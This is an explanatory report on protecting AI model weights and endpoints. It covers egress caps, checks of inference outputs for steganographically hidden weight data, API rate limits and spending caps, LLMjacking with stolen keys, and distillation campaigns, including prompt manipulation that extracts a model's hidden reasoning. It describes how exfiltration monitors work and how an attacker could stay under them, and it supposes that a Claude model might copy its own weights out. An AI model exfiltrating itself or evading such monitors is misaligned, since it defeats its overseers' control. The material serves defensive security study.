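Anthropic began using egress limits when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Most of the other controls it introduced then were established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic called this one "a more unique, experimental control" and described its first version as preliminary. If somebody's bandwidth use looks unusual, security systems can block the traffic.

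In the announcement, Anthropic said it expected that "over time" the limits would be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This implies that the limits were not yet that low. Anthropic also saw them as preparation in case it one day had to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

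To set a limit without breaking anything, engineers first have to find out which programs send data out, how much they send and why. Anthropic reported that this work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. An unusual transfer is much easier to spot when engineers know what the routine ones are for. For a company whose models are too small for a cap to protect, this inventory may be the most useful part of setting one.

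By February 2026, Anthropic no longer described its limits as "preliminary". It listed network-level restrictions on transfer rates first among its notable controls and said that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic also counted them as a protection against its own AI. If Claude Opus 4.6 tried to copy its weights to an outside machine, the limits would hinder it, and employees who watch for jobs with unusual outgoing traffic might catch it. Egress limits were still on the list in August 2026, ai.rud.is reports, though they may be among the six controls with redacted caveats. Each new site needs its own limits and someone to monitor them, and according to the same post, Anthropic expects protection to get harder as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity.

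Anthropic has not published the rates in any of these documents, so outsiders can't calculate how many hours or months the limits would delay a theft. Publishing the rates would also help a thief stay under the limits.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Some of the experts RAND consulted were enthusiastic about output limits and others were sceptical, but much depends on the system each had in mind. A model that only a few hundred researchers use, and that returns mostly text and test scores, could run over a very slow connection without its users noticing. A popular chatbot needs a much faster one, because it may send out as much data every day as the whole model contains. Training across several sites is even harder to cap, because the sites continually exchange updates that can be as large as the weights themselves. A limit on those links low enough to stop a thief would also stop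 the training.

The traffic estimates above suggest that the sceptics have the stronger argument about a frontier company's most popular products, at least if a cap is the only defence. The enthusiasts have the stronger argument about unreleased models, which may also be the ones most worth protecting because outsiders can't use them without stealing them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) supports capping outgoing data on a network that has no public customers. The preliminary draft comes from a non-profit task force of security specialists, some from frontier laboratories, and its main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The weights sit in closed areas of the network called "weight enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. The draft assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to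 leave the enclave, and it calls for other controls wherever that assumption fails.

It also suggests ways to keep the outputs small. A laboratory could move programs that need a lot of data into the enclave, send out totals instead of individual results, and remove the long chains of reasoning that models write before they answer. The strongest model could write only a plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave would carry it out.

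Anything too large for the connection has to travel under guard on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. One speculative alternative in the draft is for each site to train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day.

### Why the limit should be in hardware

A cap set in software is stored in a configuration file or on a router, and anyone who administers that machine can change it. An ordinary criminal may never gain that access, but from SL4 upwards, RAND's scale concerns state agencies. A laboratory has to assume that such an agency could take over the router, raise the limit, copy the weights and restore the old limit. A dishonest network administrator could do the same.

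An attacker cannot remotely raise a limit set by hardware. If the only link out of the enclave uses equipment that can carry at most a megabit per second, somebody has to enter the building and change the equipment to send data any faster. Guards and cameras can deal with that more easily than with stolen passwords. Thiergart and colleagues describe the hardware cap as a backstop that holds even if an attack goes undetected. They still ask for monitoring, because a patient thief can send data out slowly enough to stay below the cap.

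The stronger a limit fixed in hardware is, the more inconvenient it is, because a laboratory can't raise it for an afternoon when demand surges or an urgent repair requires a large transfer. The limit also doesn't cover data that leaves without using the link, such as on a disk in somebody's bag. *text compression can help secure model weights* speculates that a physical limit might help even if a state seized the whole data centre, since it could give the owner time to retake the machines. But it adds that this is probably wrong in some way, because the state might open the hardware and read the weights without using the network.

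### Checking the answers for hidden data

A cap limits how much data leaves but doesn't check what the data contains. An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and the volume of traffic would look normal. Simple filters can catch crude attempts, such as long strings of numbers or text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but they miss messages that read naturally.

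Rinberg and colleagues proposed a stronger check in a 2025 paper. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. If the server returned a different token, either there was an error or somebody interfered.

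The system keeps a tamper-evident log of every request, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of the requests on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results with the logged answers, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Verifying an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the server already has the full text and can check all of its tokens at once.

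Honest servers don't always reproduce the same answer, though. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The detector therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to return each token and flags the improbable ones. To avoid being flagged, a thief must hide the stolen data within this natural variation. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic remained available to the thief. For a one-terabyte model with a terabyte of traffic a day, this lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. Their paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

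Those results hold only if the attacker cannot alter the log, predict which answers will be checked, break into the verification server or send signals by other means, such as the timing of the answers. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the laboratory has one more machine to protect.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. At a rate of one per 10,000 tokens, 250 answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 method rated as dangerous. The rule raised false alarms in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers and missed the simpler of two simulated attacks every time. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this rule was only one way of using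 its method.

Their alternative adds up weak evidence from many answers. It concentrates on mismatches where the expected token had won clearly, because rounding errors seldom explain those. Simply counting answers with any mismatch would be nearly useless, as between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each answer by

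1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one. The value of λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts and is chosen using only earlier answers. The score works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that something is wrong. On harmless traffic, the gambler can't expect to gain, so the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a clear win, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. Adding a 0.5% chance that q is too low brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

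Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Against an attacker who couldn't reconstruct the server's random choices, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no alarms on harmless traffic. An attacker was harder to catch if they could reconstruct the choices and interfered only where two tokens were nearly tied. On one model, the monitor detected every leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another model with greater natural variation, it detected no leaks within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

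At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would still need about 17 years to carry out two terabytes, even at a million tokens per second. Stealing a 10-megabyte adapter from the company with 0.7 gigabytes of daily traffic would take about two weeks, compared with 20 minutes if the thief had the whole connection. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into roughly 30 answers, so the method protects large models far better than it protects small secrets.

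The 1% guarantee also holds only while the traffic resembles the harmless traffic used to set up the monitor. The laboratory may have to measure q again after a new model, a change in the server software or a shift in what customers ask, and all three happen often at frontier companies. Keri Warr, a co-author of both papers, works at Anthropic, but the company did not include this kind of checking among the ten notable controls in its February 2026 report.

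## How are calls to a model endpoint limited?

A query rate limit applies to each caller separately, unlike an egress limit, so a developer can keep an endpoint open to the public and still restrict how much any one customer takes from it. The endpoint has to identify each caller before it can apply the limit.

### The path of a request

Suppose an online shop uses Claude to answer its customers' questions. The shop's program sends each question to Anthropic's endpoint along with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the shop's account. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that lets one program use another.)

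The endpoint first authenticates the caller by checking that the key is valid. The key also identifies the caller's organisation and workspace, which is one of the compartments into which a customer can divide an account. The endpoint then checks whether that workspace has permission to use the requested model. Next, it checks the caller's recent use against its quota. Only a request that passes all three checks reaches the model, where the heavy computation happens.

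A caller that has used up its allowance gets error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests. According to *Rate limits*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, the error usually includes the number of seconds to wait. Successful responses include the remaining allowance and when it will refill.

Authentication shows only that the caller has the key. Anthropic's staff need a physical device to reach the weights, but the shop's program has to run unattended, so it can't rely on someone pressing a button. Anyone who copies the key can therefore use the account as the shop does.

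### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. The "tokens" here are permits to make a request, not pieces of text. The bucket gains r permits every minute until it holds B. Each request uses one permit, and the endpoint refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

A caller starts with at most B permits and gains at most rt more in t minutes, so the largest number of requests it can make in that time is

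B + rt.

If a bucket holds 60 permits and refills at 60 a minute, a caller that starts with a full bucket can send 60 requests at once and then one every second. In the first hour it can make 60 + 60 × 60 = 3,660 requests. If it continues at full speed, it can make only 3,600 in the second hour, because it has already used the saved permits.

A simpler method would count requests and reset the count to zero at the start of every minute. Under a limit of 60, a caller could send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, or 120 in two seconds. The bucket allows at most 62 in that time. A smaller bucket restricts bursts further. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. If that bucket holds a single permit, a caller can still make 3,601 requests in an hour but never two at the same moment.

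### Tokens, time and money

Counting requests works well when they all cost about the same, but requests to a language model vary widely in cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 100-token question with a 100-token answer costs about half a cent. A request that contains 200,000 tokens of program code and gets 20,000 tokens back costs $2.40, 500 times as much. The caller who can make 3,660 requests in an hour could run up a bill of $18 or nearly $8,800, depending on the size of the requests and answers.

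OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, describes in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* how an attacker can overload a service with very long inputs or unusually demanding questions. In a "denial of wallet" attack, the service keeps running and the victim pays for a flood of requests. OWASP moved the risk from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list. A vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of that ranking and incident data determines the rest, so the rise reflects growing concern more than measured losses. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), models that reason at length and agents that call other tools let an attacker trigger a lot of computation with one cheap message. Limits on the number of requests are no longer enough, and in the new entry OWASP calls for controls that count tokens, caps on spending and "circuit breakers" that stop runaway agents.

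Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Each minute, a customer in Start, the lowest of its standard tiers, can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. A customer who reaches any of these limits has to wait. The endpoint estimates the input tokens when a request arrives. It counts output tokens as the model writes them, because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be.

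Providers may also cap the number of requests in progress. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the servers handle about ten at once when each takes ten seconds, but 600 when each takes ten minutes. Anthropic applies this type of cap to batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later. A Start customer can have up to 200,000 batch requests waiting.

A caller can stay just below these limits all month and still run up a large bill, so Anthropic also caps monthly spending. The table shows how quickly a customer using Fable 5.2 at the maximum rate would reach the cap, at standard prices and without reusing any stored text.

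| Tier | Most the token limits allow | Monthly spending cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $8 a minute | $500 | About an hour |
| Build | $24 a minute | $1,000 | About 42 minutes |
| Scale | $64 a minute | $200,000 | About 52 hours |

Without the monthly spending cap, a customer on Anthropic's Start tier could owe about $346,000 after 30 days, so for a small company the cap matters far more than the rate limits. The largest customers, on the Custom tier, have no monthly cap.

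### Who shares an allowance?

The same number can be strict or generous depending on what it applies to.

| The limit applies to | How a caller can get more | Who may suffer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Each key | Create more keys | Few people, if every program has its own key |
| Each user | Open more accounts or borrow a colleague's | People who share a login |
| The whole organisation | Register a second organisation | Every program in the company, if one of them uses up the allowance |
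| A network address | Rent addresses elsewhere | Everyone in an office or university that shares one address |

A limit by network address is crude, but it can work before anybody has logged in, so it suits a free public service. Anthropic sets its limits for the whole organisation, so creating extra keys doesn't raise a customer's limit. However, a faulty test program could use up the shared limit and lock out the same company's paying customers. To prevent this, an administrator can give each workspace a lower limit. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which always leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

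### What thieves do with stolen keys

In 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack it called LLMjacking (LLM for large language model). The attackers broke into a server through an unpatched flaw, copied its cloud credentials and ran a script that could test such credentials on ten AI services. They tested access to one model by requesting an answer of minus one token. An error message about the invalid number, rather than "access denied", showed that the credentials could use the model. The test, which Sysdig found in the logs, produced no answer and used no tokens, so a token quota would not have stopped it.

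Sysdig calculated its worst-case loss of more than $46,000 a day from the quota. The service allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average price of 1.6 cents per thousand, which comes to $11,520 a day. Because the limit applied to each region separately, an attacker who used four regions could spend four times as much.

Later victims received bills of this size. KPMG reports that a three-person development team in Mexico, which usually paid $180 a month, was charged more than $82,000 in 48 hours after somebody stole its Google Cloud key. According to news reports that KPMG cites, a default setting added to the risk because it could give old keys access to Google's Gemini models without their owners doing anything. Developers had published these keys for services such as Maps, when publishing them was harmless.

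Unit 42, the research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Within minutes of stealing the credentials, the thieves had connected them to a "transfer station", a service that resells access to AI models at a fraction of the official price. The buyers are often developers who want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't offer its service. The station spreads their requests over a pool of keys. Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, in a campaign that supplied a similar marketplace. The attackers scanned the internet for exposed AI systems and tried placeholder keys on them, so a company that runs its own model can also be a victim.

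Quotas can also take effect too late. In May 2026, an intruder in a cloud account gave administrator privileges to a compromised identity and filled in the form that unlocks access to AI models. The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to slow them down, according to SiliconANGLE's account of a report by the security company CrowdStrike. For comparison, Anthropic's highest published limit is 13,000 requests a minute, so even a caller who starts with a full bucket of 13,000 permits could make at most 39,000 requests in two minutes.

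A spending cap would have helped the team in Mexico most. The thieves spent about $1,700 an hour, so a $500 cap would have stopped them after roughly 18 minutes. But it would also have stopped the team's own product until the team raised the cap or the month ended. Thieves who use up a quota cause the same disruption without running up a large bill, and THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) lists exhausted quotas among the harms of LLMjacking.

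Caps have other weaknesses. Unit 42 found that many providers set no limit on tokens by default, to avoid interrupting customers' work. It also warns that thieves who take over a developer's privileged account can remove the billing limits, switch off the usage alerts and create new keys. A cap that the provider sets is harder to remove than one the customer sets. At Anthropic, an administrator can lower the organisation's cap freely but has to ask the company to raise it above the tier's maximum. Having to ask is only a modest obstacle if the provider approves requests easily. Sysdig described the forms for unlocking models as "more of a speed bump", and the intruder in the CrowdStrike case filled one in.

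IBM's *LLMjacking* says that some thefts have exceeded usage caps. A cap may also cover less than it seems to. Anthropic's documentation warns that a spending limit on an organisation's default workspace might not count some usage, including some work by agents, although the organisation-wide limit does count it.

Unit 42 therefore recommends setting alerts for unusual spending alongside the caps, and replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly. It also suggests accepting requests only from the company's own network, so that a stolen key would not work from a transfer station. Palo Alto Networks sells products for several of these tasks, but a customer can set a spending limit and replace old keys without buying anything.

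### One model, two levels of access

Besides setting quotas on how much a caller can use a model, a provider can restrict what the caller uses it for. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which lets them do more in those fields.

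When the safeguards flag a Fable user's question, a weaker model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. Developers using the API must set up this fallback themselves. The safeguards check the content of each question, so they apply however few questions somebody asks. A rate limit would be almost useless here, since one good answer about how to break into a power station could be enough to cause harm.

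For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides access into three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and building attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
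| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos, so an independent researcher with a government-issued photo ID can get access, but only for defensive work. The program applies least privilege to the endpoint. Anthropic advises companies to keep each tier in a separate workspace or role and to give most employees no special access. If an organisation on the API exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the access the program gives them until it is back within the limit.

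The program also treats permanent keys as too dangerous for this kind of access. On the API, Red Team and Specialized customers must turn keys off. Defense customers can use keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. After that, their software needs short-lived credentials, which it can get by proving its identity to the platform it runs on. In the April 2026 incident, contractors used a key to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. A seven-day expiry would have cut that time at least in half, unless the flaw that exposed the first key had also exposed its replacement.

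Anthropic can check who applies, but it relies partly on what applicants say about their own security. For example, organisations attest that they use strong logins, and Red Team applicants attest that they run background checks on staff. An approved company with a dishonest employee could still misuse the model. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it prohibits some uses in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Graded access also doesn't restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

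Honest users lose time waiting for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but it said in its October 2026 guidance that Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A self-employed tester who applies as an individual cannot get Red Team Access. Even after approval, the safeguards may block permitted work.

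### What quotas cost ordinary users

Coding agents reach rate limits more easily than people do. A person chatting with a model sends a message every minute or so, whereas an agent may send dozens in that time as it reads files, runs tests and corrects mistakes. SitePoint calculates that such work could use up an allowance of 50 requests a minute in less than ten seconds. Claude Code often retries failed steps automatically, so it may use up the allowance before the developer notices a failure.

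Agents also use far more input than their users see, because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the agent has sent about 2.55 million. Anthropic can store text that a program sends repeatedly and, for most models, doesn't count the reused text towards the limit. With perfect reuse, only the 100,000 new tokens would count. Without this feature, a developer could reach the limit about 25 times sooner.

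An agent that reaches a per-minute limit can usually wait and carry on. A monthly spending cap is more disruptive because, once a customer reaches it, Anthropic refuses every request, including automatic retries, until the first day of the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. An agent moving a company's files to a new system could stop with half of them moved.

A customer can also get an error while well below the published limits, because Anthropic restricts how fast a customer's use can grow. Each minute, use can rise only a set amount above its recent peak. A company that starts a large job at full speed every night may have to increase its use gradually instead. The rule might also slow down a thief who takes over a little-used account, although it exempts batch jobs and Anthropic doesn't present it as a defence against theft.

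It is often hard to tell whether a provider limits use because it is short of computing capacity or because it fears abuse. Anthropic gives both reasons for its limits. Its error codes help a little. Chen (2026) explains that a 429 error means the customer has reached its own limit, while a 529 error means Anthropic's servers are full, even if the customer is within its limit. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions after some subscribers had run Claude Code around the clock and others had shared or resold their accounts. Running an agent all night uses scarce capacity but doesn't threaten security, whereas reselling an account hides who is using the model.

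Anthropic has instead raised its limits for developers who pay by the token. MindStudio's *Claude API Token Limits Just Jumped 10x* reports that the lowest tier went from 30,000 input tokens a minute to 500,000 in one step, and that every other tier also increased. If a provider limits use because it is short of computers, it can safely raise the limit when it gets more. Raising it nearly seventeenfold would have been reckless if the old limit had been an important defence against abuse.

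The limits on new customers are more clearly a security measure. Anthropic may start them below its standard tiers and raise their limits as they build up a history, which it describes as part of preventing "fraud and abuse". This makes a new account less useful to a criminal, but it also makes an old account with a good record more valuable to steal because it has higher limits.

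## Why have rate limits not stopped rivals from copying models?

Rate limits on an endpoint stop a single account from running up a huge bill or overloading the servers. They do little against a rival company that spreads its requests across thousands of accounts, so that each account's usage looks ordinary. If the company collects enough of a model's answers, it can train its own model to answer in much the same way without stealing the weights.

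### Early copies of simple models

Researchers worked out how to copy models through their endpoints long before chatbots became popular. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), attacked small predictive models hosted by Amazon and the start-up BigML. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. Anyone who knows the inputs and p can reverse the last step:

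w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

When a two-class logistic regression model returns probabilities, each query supplies one equation. A model with n inputs has n + 1 unknown numbers, so n + 1 suitable queries are enough to work them all out. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have stretched that to only about 11 minutes. Omitting probabilities from the answers slowed copying but did not prevent it.

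A frontier language model has far too many weights for anyone to recover them all this way, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how to recover one layer. A language model's last layer converts a list of h internal numbers into tens of thousands of scores, one for each token the model might write next. The scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions. Someone who collects more than h full sets of scores can work out h and then reconstruct the layer, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The team did this for two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

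OpenAI and Google responded by making their endpoints reveal less about the scores. Most customers only read the text, so the change barely affected them. But a provider can't withhold the text itself, and rivals can distill a model from text alone.

### How distillation works

The distiller assembles a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher. It keeps the answers that pass some check, for example code that runs correctly. A training program then shows each task to the weaker model, the student, and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. Specifically, it tries to reduce

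−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The total reaches zero only if the student was certain to write the same answer. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at tasks that were not in the set.

A laboratory without a reliable way to score its own model's attempts at a task can also use a stronger teacher model to score them. It needs these scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well.

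The most valuable material is often the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model little about how to solve the next one. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, student models trained on the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

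A cap on outgoing data does not stop rivals from using a model's answers to copy it. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 64 gigabytes, roughly 3% of the size of a two-terabyte model, and the developer meant to send every answer.

### Many accounts, modest use

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

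| Laboratory | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. At one request a minute, an account could make that many in about 11 hours. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. At the same pace, 3,400 exchanges would take less than two and a half days.

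Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign with even fewer requests per account. CyberScoop reports that it allegedly used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. Each account would have averaged about 27 requests a day, or little more than one an hour, and many honest users send more than 27 in a morning.

The total a distiller can collect is

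number of accounts × requests per account per day × number of days.

If a provider halves the number of requests each account can make per day, the distiller can double the number of accounts or take twice as long. To make the 16 million exchanges in the February case take a full year, Anthropic would have had to limit each of the 24,000 accounts to fewer than two requests a day, which is too few for any customer to do useful work.

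Spending caps would not have caught these accounts either. At the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, 670 answers of 1,000 tokens cost about $27, plus a little for the questions, while the monthly cap in Anthropic's lowest standard tier is $500.

Request limits don't explain why the campaigns needed so many accounts. Alibaba's alleged total averages 476 requests a minute, while a single customer in that lowest tier can now send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000, although the token limit and spending cap would stop that customer much sooner. Anthropic's description of the campaigns suggests other reasons. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services, like the "transfer stations" that resell stolen keys. Anthropic also bans accounts when it catches them, and a service with thousands of accounts can keep running when it loses some. One proxy network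 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Just Security, replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

Similarities among the accounts exposed the campaigns. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

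A provider that can link such accounts can apply one limit to the whole group, which would be much harder to get round. But distillers are hard to tell from busy customers. An insurance company that sorts 50,000 claims with the same instructions also sends many near-identical requests about a narrow subject, and a university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. Some traffic also reaches Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so two firms may each hold part of the evidence that links two accounts.

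For that reason, Anthropic began sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened checks on applications to the special programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the fraudulent accounts had exploited most. Stricter checks do not change any rate limit, but they make each account more expensive to obtain, which adds up for a campaign that needs 25,000 of them.

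US government agencies have since recommended a similar approach. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one subscriber would need. According to the agencies, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription has a flat price, so sharing lowers the cost of each answer.

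### Accusations and replies

The advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

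The targeted companies and the White House have also made accusations. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 requests that Google says it found against Gemini, and a memo to the US Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek. In April 2026, a White House memo alleged that Chinese operators were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, ASIS International reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse case in it that involved a model from the company's strongest class, Fable and Mythos, was a distillation campaign.

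China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. A paper from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had described distillation the same way in May. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

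Anthropic agrees with the second point, so it does little to settle the dispute. The company calls distillation a legitimate method and says frontier laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms. The ministry denied that these occurred.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. It matched network addresses and details attached to the requests, and for some campaigns other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but the post describes it without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these laboratories and argues in the same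 post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The dates as printed can't be right, because R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, which may account for part of the list. The error doesn't show that the campaigns never happened, but it is a reason for caution about the advisory's details.

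People disagree more about how much the copying helped than about whether it happened. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the effort a company puts into collecting data shows how much it wanted the data, which may differ from how much its models gained. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the newsletter writer natolambert doubts that using Claude as a grader helped DeepSeek much, because the number of samples was very small. He thinks distillation matters more at an earlier stage, when a student model learns reasoning habits by predicting the teacher's text. On that view, a rival gains much more from collecting a model's reasoning than from collecting its grades.

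### Hiding the reasoning

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both focusing on hiding their models' exact reasoning from customers, who still received the answers.

Protecting a model's reasoning is harder than leaving it out of the reply, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. A cleverly phrased request may get the model to repeat anything it can read. OpenAI discovered a campaign that relied on this and described it on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The earliest activity it had seen dated from the first week of July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models to bring out the protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Least privilege inside the company could not have helped, because the operators never needed an employee's access.

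OpenAI set out its countermeasures on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It combines model training, safeguards on individual requests and investigations of whole campaigns. Some of the safeguards are classifiers, smaller programs that look for signs of leaked reasoning, including in data the model passes to outside tools. OpenAI also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. O'Shei explains that if a customer changes an earlier message, the endpoint discards the reasoning that followed.

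In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese news site, adds that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI used six attack models in the tests.

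If attempts succeed independently, an attacker needs about two tries for each success at a 54% success rate and about 500 at 0.2%. The lower rate makes rate limits useful again. At one request a minute, the attacker waits more than eight hours for a single success instead of about two minutes. An account that sets off a classifier hundreds of times is also easy to identify and ban. However, the assumption of independence favours the defender. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it until OpenAI notices, so one success may lead to many more.

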